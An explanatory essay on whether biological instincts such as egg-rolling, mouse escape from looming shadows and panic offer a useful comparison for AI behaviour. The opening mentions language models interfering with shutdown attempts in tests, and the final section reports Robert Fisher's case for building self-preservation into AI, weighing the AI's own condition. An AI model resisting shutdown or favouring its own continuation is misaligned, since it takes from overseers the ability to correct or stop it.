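# Biological instincts and the behaviour of AI systems: how far the comparison holds

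## Instinct, reflex, program and learned weights

An instinct is a behaviour typical of a species that develops reliably in its members without teaching or practice. Warblers fly south in autumn, newly hatched turtles crawl towards the sea, and many animals run or freeze when they notice a predator. Since about 1960, biologists and popular writers have often explained such behaviour by comparing the animal to a computer. In this comparison, DNA holds the program, and an instinct is the part that handles a particular situation, such as meeting a predator. People now also compare AI systems to animals. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce text that reads like panic, and in some tests they have interfered with attempts to shut them down. People therefore ask whether software has acquired something like a survival instinct, and whether it could, given that it has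 no ancestors that had to escape predators.

How good the comparison is depends partly on what an instinct is, and biologists use the word loosely. Blumberg (2016), in *Development evolving*, repeats a list of eight meanings that the biologist Patrick Bateson collected. An instinct may be behaviour that is present at birth, is not learned, develops before the animal uses it, never changes once developed, is shared by every member of the species, evolved as an adaptation, is produced by a distinct module in the brain, or is an effect of genes. A behaviour can fit one meaning and not another, as with walking, which nearly all humans do but none can do at birth. Blumberg rejects "hardwired" and "pre-programmed" as descriptions of instincts because species-typical behaviour develops anew in each individual, with the help of experiences that nearly every member of the species has. Defining instinct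 as behaviour that develops reliably leaves open how far that behaviour is "built in".

### The goose and the egg

The standard example comes from *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), by Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the study of animal behaviour in its natural setting. The greylag nests on the ground, and eggs sometimes roll out. The goose looks at the egg, rises, stretches out her neck, lays the underside of her bill on top of the egg and bends her neck to draw it back to the nest, swinging her bill from side to side as she pulls. Fabian Müller describes these steps in the University of Basel's *Hardwired Programs* and adds that the behaviour does not change if someone removes the egg or replaces it with an artificial object. Ethologists call the displaced egg a releaser and the movement a fixed action pattern, because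 once triggered, it continues to the end.

"Does not change" is slightly too strong, because even this textbook case of a fixed pattern has a flexible part. The sideways swing is a taxis, the first word in the 1938 title, which means a movement that a stimulus steers while it is under way. The swing keeps the egg on course. When there is no egg to balance, the swing stops but the pull towards the nest continues.

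The empty pull also does not prove that the goose's brain stores a recorded sequence of movements. An online simulation, *Fixed Action Pattern*, reproduces the effect with a control system, a mechanism that compares some quantity with a target and acts to reduce the difference. When the quantity suddenly disappears, as the egg did, the movement continues in the same way. An observer who sees only the bird cannot tell which mechanism produces the movement, and the same difficulty arises whenever someone infers from an AI system's output what the system stores.

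### Reflex, drive and "panic reflex"

A reflex is a fast, stereotyped response to a stimulus, made without deliberation, such as a blink or a knee jerk. Egg-rolling looks like a longer reflex, and for some years Lorenz thought of instincts in roughly that way. *The early theoretical development of Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004) traces his reliance on the chain-reflex theory, which treats an instinct as a string of reflexes. The theory had trouble explaining why animals search for the stimulus that will release a behaviour, since a reflex occurs only in response to a stimulus. It also did little to explain why animals sometimes perform an instinctive movement with no object present. In a 1937 paper, influenced by the physiologist Erich von Holst, Lorenz accepted that causes inside the animal help to produce the behaviour.

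A drive is an inner cause of behaviour, a standing tendency to seek or avoid something across many situations. Hunger can send an animal hunting, begging, or back to where it found food yesterday, so no single movement defines it. Tinbergen modelled instinct itself on this idea. In his 1951 book, he described instinct as a built-in motivational system that works like a hydraulic mechanism, as Beer (2020) recounts in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*. Critics objected that he had assumed innateness and that the model had no credible physiological basis, and Tinbergen largely conceded.

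The difference between a response and a drive matters for AI because "survival instinct" can mean either. A system might have a specific response to a particular threat but no general tendency to keep itself running.

"Panic reflex" is a popular expression with no fixed scientific meaning, and people apply it to several things:

- Startle is the sudden contraction of muscles at a loud noise. It takes a fraction of a second and is a reflex in the strict sense.
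- Freezing is immobility in the face of danger. The animal stays alert, and it may hold still for minutes.
- Flight is a run for safety, and it usually depends on where the animal's shelter lies.
- A human panic attack is a surge of intense fear, with a pounding heart and shortness of breath, that builds over minutes and often comes with no danger in sight.

Only startle deserves the name reflex.

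### Where an AI system's behaviour comes from

Most software does what a programmer's source code specifies. For example, lift doors that reopen when something interrupts a beam of light can work by a hard-coded rule, which is a condition and an action that someone wrote explicitly. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, and deleting it removes the behaviour.

A neural network also runs on source code, but most of that code describes arithmetic. The network multiplies incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Its output depends on these weights. A large language model has billions of them or more, and they are set by training, not written by hand. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour will generally find no single weight responsible for it. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a pattern spread across many weights,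 but only by running experiments.

The text a language model receives at run time also shapes what it does. The company that deploys the model usually places a block of text, the system prompt, before every conversation. The user's messages follow, often with documents or web search results. This text changes the output without changing the weights, and it stops influencing the model once it is removed from the input. A reply that sounds frightened may therefore result partly from the weights and partly from a prompt that described a frightening scene.

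Training sets a language model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a very large, mostly human-written collection of text. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text is "she smelled smoke and ran" and the model, given the first four words, assigns "ran" a probability of 0.20. The penalty is then −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. If the probability of "ran" rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to about 1.39. After trillions of predictions, the weights capture many regularities of human writing, including what people tend to say and do when they are in danger.

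A pretrained model continues text. Post-training makes it act as an assistant, or as an agent that takes actions over many steps. Developers first show the model examples of the behaviour they want, then commonly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, is a number in the training program, and the procedure doesn't require the model to know or care about it.

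### The "genetic program"

The claim that animals run on programs entered the scientific literature twice in 1961. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961) wanted to show how biologists could speak of purpose without supposing a designer or a vital force. The DNA of the fertilised egg controls how the nervous system, sense organs and hormones develop, and he called it "the program for the behavior computer of this individual". He argued that an animal avoiding a predator acts purposefully in the same mechanical sense as a computer responding appropriately to its inputs, and that natural selection favours a program that guarantees an instant and correct response to a potential enemy.

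Mayr thought that such programs could include instructions to learn. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, but once independent it seeks out other cowbirds although it has never seen one. It inherits something like a picture of its own kind. A gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire such a picture, and it accepts as its parent the first moving object that it can follow. Mayr counted both animals' behaviour as programmed. People who now contrast "programmed" with "learned" use "programmed" more narrowly than he did.

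The molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod had described the genome as containing a program five months earlier, in a paper with a much narrower subject. It dealt with how bacteria regulate protein production, and in a speculative last paragraph they wrote that the genome contains "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". In *The “Genetic Program”*, Peluffo (2015) points out that the exact phrase "genetic program" occurs in neither publication, and suspects that Mayr's idea and Monod's had a common origin. He also cites Michel Morange's suggestion that Jacob and Monod may have meant a program in the older sense of a schedule of steps, like the countdown to a rocket launch. If Morange is right, one of the two founding texts of the idea that DNA is software was not about software. Jacob did later speak of a computer language in the chromosomes, but in a 1979 television interview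 he refused to apply the idea to mental qualities, and said that the program settles such matters as whether a child is human or an elephant.

The metaphor of DNA as software for the body's hardware persists. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, describes it as common but objects that information alone cannot keep a living body in repair.

Richard Dawkins offered a more careful version in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that genes cannot steer an animal from moment to moment because they act by directing the manufacture of proteins, which is far too slow when a predator is seconds away. He compared genes to the author of a chess program, who cannot help the machine once the game has begun and cannot list the right move for every position beforehand because there are too many positions. She can only supply the rules and some general advice on strategy in advance. He added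 that genes can cope with an unpredictable world by building in a capacity to learn, together with a list of what counts as rewarding (a sweet taste) or unpleasant (pain). This version of the comparison is quite close to reinforcement learning and far from the lift door, though the word "program" covers both.

### DNA, code, weights, evolution and training

Discussions of instinct in AI systems tend to conflate three comparisons: DNA with code, DNA with weights, and evolution with training. These need to be assessed separately because one can be sound even if another is not.

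Like source code, DNA is a string of symbols that can be copied repeatedly with few errors, and it exists before the behaviour happens. But a computer exists before anyone loads a program onto it, whereas in Mayr's account DNA directs the construction of the computer it programs. No stretch of goose DNA lists the movements of the neck the way a line of code lists what lift doors should do.

Weights seem a closer match for DNA in origin, because nobody wrote either and both took shape through an enormous number of small changes, but they do different jobs. Weights are used at the moment of action, when a language model multiplies numbers by them to produce each word. When the goose reaches for the egg, her nervous system does the corresponding work, and its closest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a connection between two nerve cells. DNA helped to build those connections, but a genome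 is far too small to list each one in a large brain.

Comparing evolution with training does not settle what stores the result of each process. Jacob, whom Peluffo quotes, likened the genetic message to "a text without an author" that a proof-reader has been improving for over two billion years. The image suits a set of weights rather well, but the corrections come about differently. Mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs, as Mayr stressed, and selection then works through survival and reproduction. A training program calculates which direction of change would help for every weight. People also choose the training text and the scoring and decide when to stop, while natural selection, Mayr insisted, has no purpose. Learning within an animal's lifetime is arguably closer to training than evolution is, because a goose that learns where foxes hide is changing her own neural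 connections through experience.

### Four questions for every case

Mayr thought many quarrels about causes in biology come from people answering different questions. Earlier writers had explained the growth of tadpoles' legs as an adaptation to life on land, and Mayr quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb's reply that a tadpole fed thyroid gland will grow legs at any age. Both explanations can be true, because Loeb's describes the mechanism that makes the legs grow and the other describes how that mechanism originated. Mayr called these proximate and ultimate causes, and he applied the terms to a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes of its departure were the shorter days and the arrival of a cold air mass, while the ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve there in winter and that natural selection had therefore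 shaped its species to migrate.

In 1963 Tinbergen made a finer division, into four questions about any behaviour, which Beer lists: what causes it (mechanism), how it develops in the individual, what its adaptive function is, and how it evolved. Tinbergen asked for equal attention to each question and to how they fit together. Taborsky (2014) says the scheme has guided behavioural biologists for five decades, but thinks its influence rests partly on a misunderstanding of Tinbergen's article.

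To cover machines as well as animals, the scheme needs some rearrangement. Mechanism splits into what stores the behaviour and what sets it off, because in a language model the answers may be as different as the weights and a sentence in the prompt. Development and evolutionary history join in the question of how the behaviour got there. Function turns into the question of whose purpose the behaviour serves, since a machine may serve its maker, its user, or conceivably itself. The goose and the lift give these answers:

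| Question | Goose rolling an egg | Lift doors reopening |
|---|---|---|
| What stores the behaviour? | Circuits in her nervous system, which her DNA helped to build | A rule in the source code |
| How did it get there? | Natural selection over many generations, then development in each goose | A programmer wrote it |
| What sets it off? | The sight of an egg, or something like one, outside the nest | An interruption of the light beam |
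| Whose purpose does it serve? | Her own reproduction, though nobody planned it | The passengers' safety, as the maker intended |

Purpose is awkward to compare across these cases. William James, quoted in the University of Basel chapter, defined instinct in 1887 as a faculty of producing certain ends without foresight of them. The goose fits his definition, since rolling the egg back to her nest helps her reproduce whether or not she foresees a gosling. With the lift, only people outside the machine have foresight. A trained AI system is harder to place because its developers had aims in training it, the people who wrote its training text had quite different ones, and it may behave in ways that serve neither group.

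## How a mouse's genome produces its escape from an overhead shadow

Few mice survive a hawk's attack and learn from it, but mice flee or freeze the first time a dark shape grows above them. This response is the best-studied relative of what is popularly called the "panic reflex". Neuroscientists can trigger it by showing such a shape on a computer screen, and can follow the signal through much of the brain.

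### A dark disc on the ceiling

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), Yilmaz and Meister put laboratory mice one at a time into an open box about half a metre square, with an opaque nest in one corner and a monitor over most of the top. Each mouse had ten minutes to explore under a plain grey screen. When it walked into the middle of the floor, the experimenter started the display. A black disc appeared overhead, grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the animal's field of view in a quarter of a second, and stayed that size for another quarter-second. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) The disc appeared fifteen times, with half-second pauses in between.

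Ten mice with no training with the disc saw only this display. Most ran to the nest, and three of them reacted in less than 250 milliseconds, before the disc had reached its full size. One mouse, already heading for the nest when the disc appeared, more than doubled its speed. The mice that did not run froze, often until the display ended.

Yilmaz and Meister suggest viewing the response as a reflex because it is about as fast and reliable as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. But the same disc made some mice run and others hold still, so the response varies more than a blink does.

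The responses of another thirty mice to variations on the display show how narrow the trigger is. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that expanded, a disc that darkened without growing, or a white disc that shrank, although the shrinking disc's dark surroundings moved inwards. The black disc had no effect when it expanded on a monitor under the floor. Among expansion speeds from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, only 35 degrees per second produced flight within a second. A moving pattern behind the disc made fast escapes rarer.

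Other laboratories get similar results, though the rates differ somewhat. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice ran to a refuge in 42 of 56 trials with an overhead disc and froze in 6. They typically set off after about half a second. When the disc expanded on a monitor at the side, they escaped in only 36 of 68 trials and took about 1.8 seconds to start.

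Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the project. Unlike the mice at Caltech, those at Harvard had fled every time and never frozen. A genetic difference is an unlikely explanation, because the mice belonged to a single inbred strain, whose members are nearly identical genetically. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that housing conditions had affected the animals' internal state, but they did not test this, and they published only the Caltech data.

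### From the eye to the legs

Detection begins in the retina. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina control defensive responses* identifies a cell, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming shapes but not to related kinds of motion. It excites two types of ganglion cell, whose fibres leave the eye. Yilmaz and Meister had already proposed that one of these types, W3, might trigger the escape, partly because background motion suppresses both W3 cells and fast escapes.

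The fibres lead to the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain that contains a map of the visual field. The inner part of the colliculus covers the space above the animal, and the outer part covers the space below. According to *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms by which the superior colliculus and parabigeminal nucleus produce defensive behaviors in rodents*, stimulating the inner part makes rodents freeze or flee, while stimulating the outer part makes them explore. This would explain why a disc under the floor did not make the mice run.

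From the colliculus, the signal passes to the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. The upper part of this column, the dorsal periaqueductal grey or dPAG, starts the escape through the brainstem and spinal cord, which move the legs. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes this route as short, with direct connections from the retina to the colliculus and from the colliculus to the periaqueductal grey. But animals often detect a predator and stay where they are for a while, because fleeing means giving up food or a good hiding place. A step between detection and movement must therefore determine whether the threat is serious enough to flee.

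*A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2018) located this decision at the connection between the colliculus and the dPAG. Mice escaped more often and more vigorously as the threat became more intense. In a simple model that describes this pattern well, the mouse flees once the level of threat exceeds a threshold, and the vigour of the escape depends on how far the threat exceeds it.

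Evans and colleagues recorded from the midbrains of freely moving mice and used light to control selected neurons. Activity in the deep layers of the colliculus followed the intensity of the threat and predicted escape. Excitatory neurons in the dPAG represented only the choice to escape, and they controlled how vigorously the mice fled. The connection from the colliculus to the dPAG was weak and unreliable, but mice needed it to escape.

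A weak connection can act as a threshold because a few signals are not enough to make the receiving neuron fire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dPAG neuron fires only if ten signals reach it at nearly the same moment, and that each signal from the colliculus has a one in five chance of getting across. If 20 collicular neurons are active, about 4 signals arrive, too few to make it fire, but if 100 are active, about 20 arrive and it fires. A strong threat is also more likely to make the neuron fire because the connection briefly strengthens with repeated use and neurons in the colliculus excite one another, which amplifies and prolongs the signal.

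The mouse's threshold for escaping results from the strength of many connections between neurons and from how easily the receiving neurons fire, so it is more like a set of weights than a hard-coded rule. A programmer could produce much the same behaviour with a single line of code that compares a threat score with a number, but no such number exists in the mouse.

Other neurons can change the threshold. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape in mice*, attribute part of this control to constantly active inhibitory neurons in the dPAG. They point out that an escaping mouse must also keep correcting its course and stop at the right place, much as the goose corrects the path of her egg. Freezing seems to depend partly on different circuits. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and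 freezing responses to looming stimuli in mice*, an overhead disc made mice either freeze at once or dash and then freeze, and the two responses involve diverging routes through the midbrain.

Experience also changes the circuit. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* reports recordings from the colliculus of 31 mice before and after an inescapable electric shock. Three weeks after the shock, neurons there fired even earlier before each dash than they had previously.

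### Two deer mice and the same threat

If the threshold depends on inherited features of the circuit, related species might inherit different thresholds. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, tested two closely related North American species. The prairie deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus bairdii*) lives in dense vegetation, and the oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) lives on open ground with little cover. All the animals came from laboratory colonies founded by wild mice, so none had met a predator.

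In the first experiment, a disc glided across the screen like a searching bird and then expanded like a diving one. Both species slowed or stopped while the disc glided. When it expanded, the prairie mice ran and the oldfield mice tended to stay still. Baier and colleagues then varied the strength of the threat by making the expanding disc fainter or darker against its grey background. They also removed the refuge hut, and in another test they replaced the disc with a rising ultrasonic tone.

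| Threat | Prairie deer mice that escaped | Oldfield mice that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Faint disc (32% contrast), five times | 10 of 27 (37%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| Darker disc (72% contrast), five times | 24 of 25 (96%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Black disc (100% contrast), five times | 25 of 27 (93%) | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Black disc, once, with a hut | 21 of 28 (75%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Black disc, once, without a hut | 17 of 23 (74%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
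| Rising ultrasonic tone | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |

Prairie mice and oldfield mice both mostly froze at the faint disc and mostly fled from repeated black ones. They differed most at intermediate threat levels. Baier and colleagues estimate that the prairie mouse switches from freezing to fleeing at roughly half the threat intensity the oldfield mouse needs. Even with the black disc, most of the oldfield mice that ran had frozen first.

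The difference between the species probably arises after the brain combines signals from sight and hearing, rather than from poorer eyesight in the oldfield mouse. Neurons in the visual layers of the colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, and the species still differed when the comparison included only mice that had visibly noticed the disc. A sound also produced the same pattern as a shadow.

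Baier and colleagues traced the difference between the two species to the dPAG. They first counted cells containing FOS, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. The two species had similar numbers of active cells in the deep colliculus, but the prairie mouse had about one and a half times as many as the oldfield mouse in the dPAG. They then recorded from the dPAG with electrodes and found that its activity rose and fell with running speed in the prairie mouse, but hardly at all in the oldfield mouse.

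These are correlations, and the running itself might have caused the extra activity. Baier and colleagues therefore manipulated the dPAG directly. Activating its neurons with light tended to make prairie mice speed up and oldfield mice slow down. Quietening them with a drug delayed prairie mice's escapes so much that their timing was indistinguishable from that of oldfield mice. The groups were small (seven prairie mice and eight oldfield mice in the light experiment), but the results of both manipulations are consistent with the recordings.

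Mice of both species could still escape when their dPAG activity was reduced, so other neural pathways must also be able to produce escape. Baier and colleagues suggest that inhibitory input to the dPAG became stronger as the oldfield mouse evolved, which raised its threshold for escape while the rest of the circuit changed little. They have not yet shown this, but they did find that the two species have similar proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the dPAG, and that these neurons fire about equally easily when tested in isolation.

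Both species inherit freezing and fleeing, but they differ in how much threat it takes to move them from freezing to fleeing. The paper's image of a dial fits this evidence better than the "brain switch" in *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts*, the announcement from the Belgian research institute VIB.

A third species, the white-footed mouse, also flees from an expanding disc. It is less closely related to the other two than they are to each other, so the oldfield mouse's tendency to freeze is probably the newer trait. Freezing makes sense on bare ground, where hawks easily spot movement, while running makes sense near cover. Baier and colleagues call natural selection a possible explanation. Harvard University's *Dash or Freeze* (2025) presents it as a finding of the study, but the two species differ in many ways besides habitat, and comparing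 them cannot establish which difference mattered.

### Panic from inside the body

A mouse responds to a disc it sees overhead, but human panic attacks often begin without a visible threat. The best evidence on how these attacks arise comes from people who have lost part of the brain circuitry involved in fear.

The amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, has a central role in fear of external threats. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed much of hers. Researchers at the University of Iowa exposed her to snakes, spiders, horror films and haunted houses without frightening her, and she also showed no fear when someone held her up at knifepoint.

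Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues tested SM and two other women with similar amygdala damage on a threat from inside the body (*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, 2013). Each took one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation and can set off about a minute of panic. John Wemmie, the senior researcher, expected the women to stay calm because he had earlier found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

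All three women panicked when they inhaled the gas. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes how they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they called the experience panic and said it was completely new to them. Only three of twelve healthy volunteers panicked on the same gas. Before inhaling it, many of the volunteers had begun to sweat and their heart rates had risen, while the three patients showed no fear.

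Three patients can show that panic is possible without a working amygdala, since even one clear case would show it, but they are much weaker evidence for the suggestion that a healthy amygdala restrains panic. Six of the fifteen participants panicked, including all three patients. If those six had been chosen at random, they would have included all three patients about 4 per cent of the time.

People without brain damage or panic disorder also respond to carbon dioxide. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people air with 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 per cent carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. Their distress increased with the dose and matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

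The term "panic reflex" therefore covers alarms that have different triggers and depend on different parts of the brain. Someone can lose their alarm at the sight of a knife but still panic when suffocating.

The experiments also don't show whether the mice feel anything. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that mammals inherit a "defensive survival circuit" rather than a fear circuit. In his account, the inherited circuit detects threats and starts defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it, while the conscious feeling of fear comes from cognitive circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If he is right, an animal could flee without being afraid, and using the word "fear" to describe its midbrain would mean assuming something that the experiment had not measured.

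Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, held the opposite view. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* describes his evidence from the defensive behaviour of rats, which involves both the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey. He used it to argue that rats and humans share an inherited emotional system that produces the feeling as well as the behaviour.

The carbon dioxide study counts against the popular idea that fearful feelings reside in the amygdala, but it does not settle whether LeDoux or Panksepp is right. The panic might have become a feeling in the cortex, as LeDoux's theory requires, or below it, as Panksepp's allows. The British Psychological Society also questioned whether women with so little experience of fear mean the same thing by the word as other people do, though SM does use it appropriately in conversation. Researchers could at least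 ask her what she felt, whereas with the mice they could only observe running and freezing.

### What "encoded in DNA" can mean

Harvard's account of the deer mice describes natural selection as "programming" the oldfield mouse to freeze, which is Mayr's metaphor from 1961. The metaphor is misleading if taken literally. A gene specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, and other stretches of DNA affect which cells make the protein, when they make it and how much. None of this DNA directly specifies running from a shadow, which the mouse can do only after the proteins have helped to build an eye, a brain and legs.

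The connection between the retina and the colliculus shows how such building works. Fibres from one side of the retina carry a lot of a receptor protein, and fibres from the other side carry little. Cells in the colliculus carry a second protein that repels fibres with the receptor, and the amount of this protein increases from front to back. Fibres with a lot of the receptor therefore stop near the front, and those with little grow on towards the back. This produces an orderly map of what the eye sees, although no gene specifies where any fibre should end. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity also cross the retina and make neighbouring cells fire together, which sharpens the map.

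Growth rules like these can link cells that detect a dark expanding shape to cells that start a run, because both kinds of cell develop in predictable places. They could not link running to the idea of a hawk, because a mouse would have to learn that idea and the cells that came to represent it would have no predictable place in its brain.

*A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953), by the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman, is the classic case against calling such behaviour innate. Lorenz regarded behaviour as innate if it appeared in an animal reared in isolation from others of its species. Lehrman objected that an animal reared alone still has experiences, and that the important question is what it has been isolated from. He cited the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who reported that a chick embryo's heartbeat moves its head up and down long before hatching. A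 newly hatched chick pecks without ever having seen grain, but parts of the pecking movement may have developed through such experience in the egg. Lehrman thought the label "innate" discouraged people from investigating that development.

His objection also applies to the looming experiments. Yilmaz and Meister's mice had never seen an expanding disc, but they were eight to twelve weeks old and had spent most of that time seeing light, movement and other mice. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice to visual threats*, investigated whether this experience affects their defensive behaviour.

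The first experiment compared mice of different ages. At 16 days, soon after their eyes had opened, 11 of 12 mice never fled from the disc. At 21 days, mice fled on about 18 per cent of presentations, and at 28 days on about 66 per cent. The rate then settled at around 50 per cent. Freezing changed little with age.

Narushima and colleagues then kept some litters in complete darkness from day 21 to day 28, the week in which escape normally becomes common. These mice fled on 22 per cent of presentations and froze on 30 per cent, while mice kept in similar boxes with normal lighting fled on 54 per cent and froze on 8 per cent. The dark-reared mice ran just as fast when they fled, and between presentations they visited the shelter about as often as the others, so weak legs or ignorance of the shelter cannot explain the difference. Since they froze so often, they evidently saw the disc, and the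 week of darkness had changed how they responded to it. The change was reversible, because dark-reared mice that were shown the disc on day 28 had recovered their tendency to flee when they saw it again a week later.

Gilbert Gottlieb, an American psychologist, had found an even less obvious influence in ducks, which he described in *Development of Species Identification in Birds* (1971). Mallard ducklings prefer the call of a mallard mother to the calls of other species, even if they hatched in an incubator and have never heard one. Gottlieb suspected that this preference depended on hearing their own calls, which duck embryos begin to make inside the egg. He muted embryos before they could make a sound and kept them away from the calls of others. After hatching, they were much less reliable at choosing a mallard mother's call over a chicken's. In later work, he restored the preference by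 playing muted embryos recordings of embryonic calls, which sound quite different from the mother's call.

Blumberg objects to the term "pre-programmed" because of findings like these. He has spent much of his career studying the twitches of sleeping newborn rats, which he thinks help the developing brain learn how the limbs are connected.

Defenders of innateness can accept nearly all of these findings and still have a good reply. Light gave the young mice no information about hawks, and hearing its own voice gave the duckling no information about why a mother is worth following. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), Lorenz argued that the real question is where the fit between an animal's behaviour and its world comes from. A mouse that has never met a bird of prey flees from a display that resembles one diving. Nothing in the mouse's own life could have supplied that match,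 so it must come from the history of its ancestors, among whom those that fled in time left more offspring. Almost every member of the species also has the experiences that development requires. An embryo that calls can hardly avoid hearing itself, so the species can evolve to depend on that experience as safely as it depends on oxygen.

The deer mice support the other half of the reply, that differences in instinct can be heritable. Laboratory-born animals of both species had the same kind of cage and the same food, yet their responses differed sharply. This does not quite prove that genes are responsible, because pups normally grow up with a mother of their own species, and mothers of the two species might treat their young differently. Exchanging newborn pups between the species would test that possibility. But such a large difference between animals in such similar surroundings is most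 likely due largely to genes.

If the difference is fully genetic, then in similar surroundings one version of the DNA leads to a brain with a higher threshold for flight than another version does. The DNA need not contain a description of freezing. The responsible stretch might affect how much of some protein an inhibitory neuron makes, and might have several unrelated effects elsewhere in the body. Baier and colleagues leave the molecular cause to future research, so nobody can yet say which stretch it is.

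"Encoded in DNA" is acceptable shorthand for saying that the mouse inherits its escape response, but it is a poor description of where the response is stored. When the shadow appears, the mouse's readiness to flee is stored in a circuit in its midbrain. Copying a network's weights therefore gives a different result from copying a genome. A copy of the weights includes everything that training put into them, whereas a clone of a mouse reared in the dark for a week would inherit its DNA but none of the effects of that week.

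## A robot vacuum that returns to its charger

When a robot vacuum's battery runs low, it stops cleaning and drives back to its charger. This is a simple form of self-protection, written by a programmer. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, the computer scientist Robert Fisher is fairly sure that his vacuum cleaner has no fear of dying. He sees "a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station", without panic.

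### The docking rule

A rule that produces this behaviour can be very short:

```
if battery_level < 20%:
    stop cleaning
    go to dock
```

Suppose the vacuum has cleaned half of the living room when its battery falls to 19 per cent. The condition is now true, so the brushes stop and the vacuum drives to its dock in the hall. Another rule sends it out again once the battery is full. The programmer planned for this case, and many real machines handle it well. According to iRobot's *How does my Robot Navigate?*, several of the company's Roomba vacuums recharge for two to three hours and then resume where they left off.

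Now suppose the owner has unplugged the dock to use the socket for a lamp. When the battery falls to 19 per cent, the vacuum drives to the dock as before, but no current flows. At 18 per cent the condition for returning is still true, but the only instruction is to go to the dock, where the vacuum already is, so it stays there until the battery is flat. A programmer could add a rule that makes the vacuum beep after ten minutes without current, but someone has to anticipate each such failure.

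Real docking systems have similar gaps. According to an iRobot user manual, a Roomba needs an infrared signal from its dock, and if it fails to dock, it keeps trying until it succeeds. Some versions that start a job away from the dock return to where they started, even if a dock is nearby. The Roomba Essentials follows the wall home, so it never finds a dock that is not on an exterior wall.

A rule can also respond to the wrong thing. Robot vacuums have cliff sensors that stop them from driving down stairs. Roborock explains in *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* that dark carpet triggers these sensors just as a drop does. Owners cannot switch the sensors off, because most homes need them. This is probably the right choice, since a false alarm leaves some carpet dirty while a missed staircase could wreck the machine. The mouse that runs from a black disc on a monitor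 makes a similar mistake, and a needless dash is usually less harmful to a mouse than failing to notice a hawk.

### Self-protection without fear

Fisher's essay is about much more capable machines than vacuum cleaners. He thinks a highly intelligent AI would know that it will eventually cease to exist, because planning requires a sense of time, and an AI with a sense of time and of itself could infer its own end. But fearing that end would also require feelings. He thinks an AI might need some feelings to function, but it is not obvious that fear of death would be one of them.

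A machine can protect itself without fearing death, and Fisher wants engineers to build in self-preservation. A machine without it would damage itself in collisions, overheat and never go for repairs, which would waste money and knowledge. Fear of death seems less useful to him, because engineers can back up an AI and restart it, and because fear might keep it from doing the right thing.

His vacuum cleaner example shows that a simple machine can protect itself without fear. It can't show that the same would be true of the complex minds he discusses, which he expects people won't be able to predict or fully understand. He also writes that something in the vacuum makes it "want to stay alive", which is a loose description of a battery check. A vacuum with a flat battery works again once someone charges it, and the rule is there because the owner wants a clean floor.

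Fisher would also limit self-preservation. He proposes that an AI add up three quantities for each action it considers:

κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃

Here φ₁ is the change in the health of all the people the action affects, φ₂ is the change in their well-being, and φ₃ is the change in the condition of the AI's own mind. The κs are weights that set how much each change counts. The AI may take any action that does not decrease the total. (Fisher calls the three quantities costs, but the rule makes sense only if higher numbers are better.)

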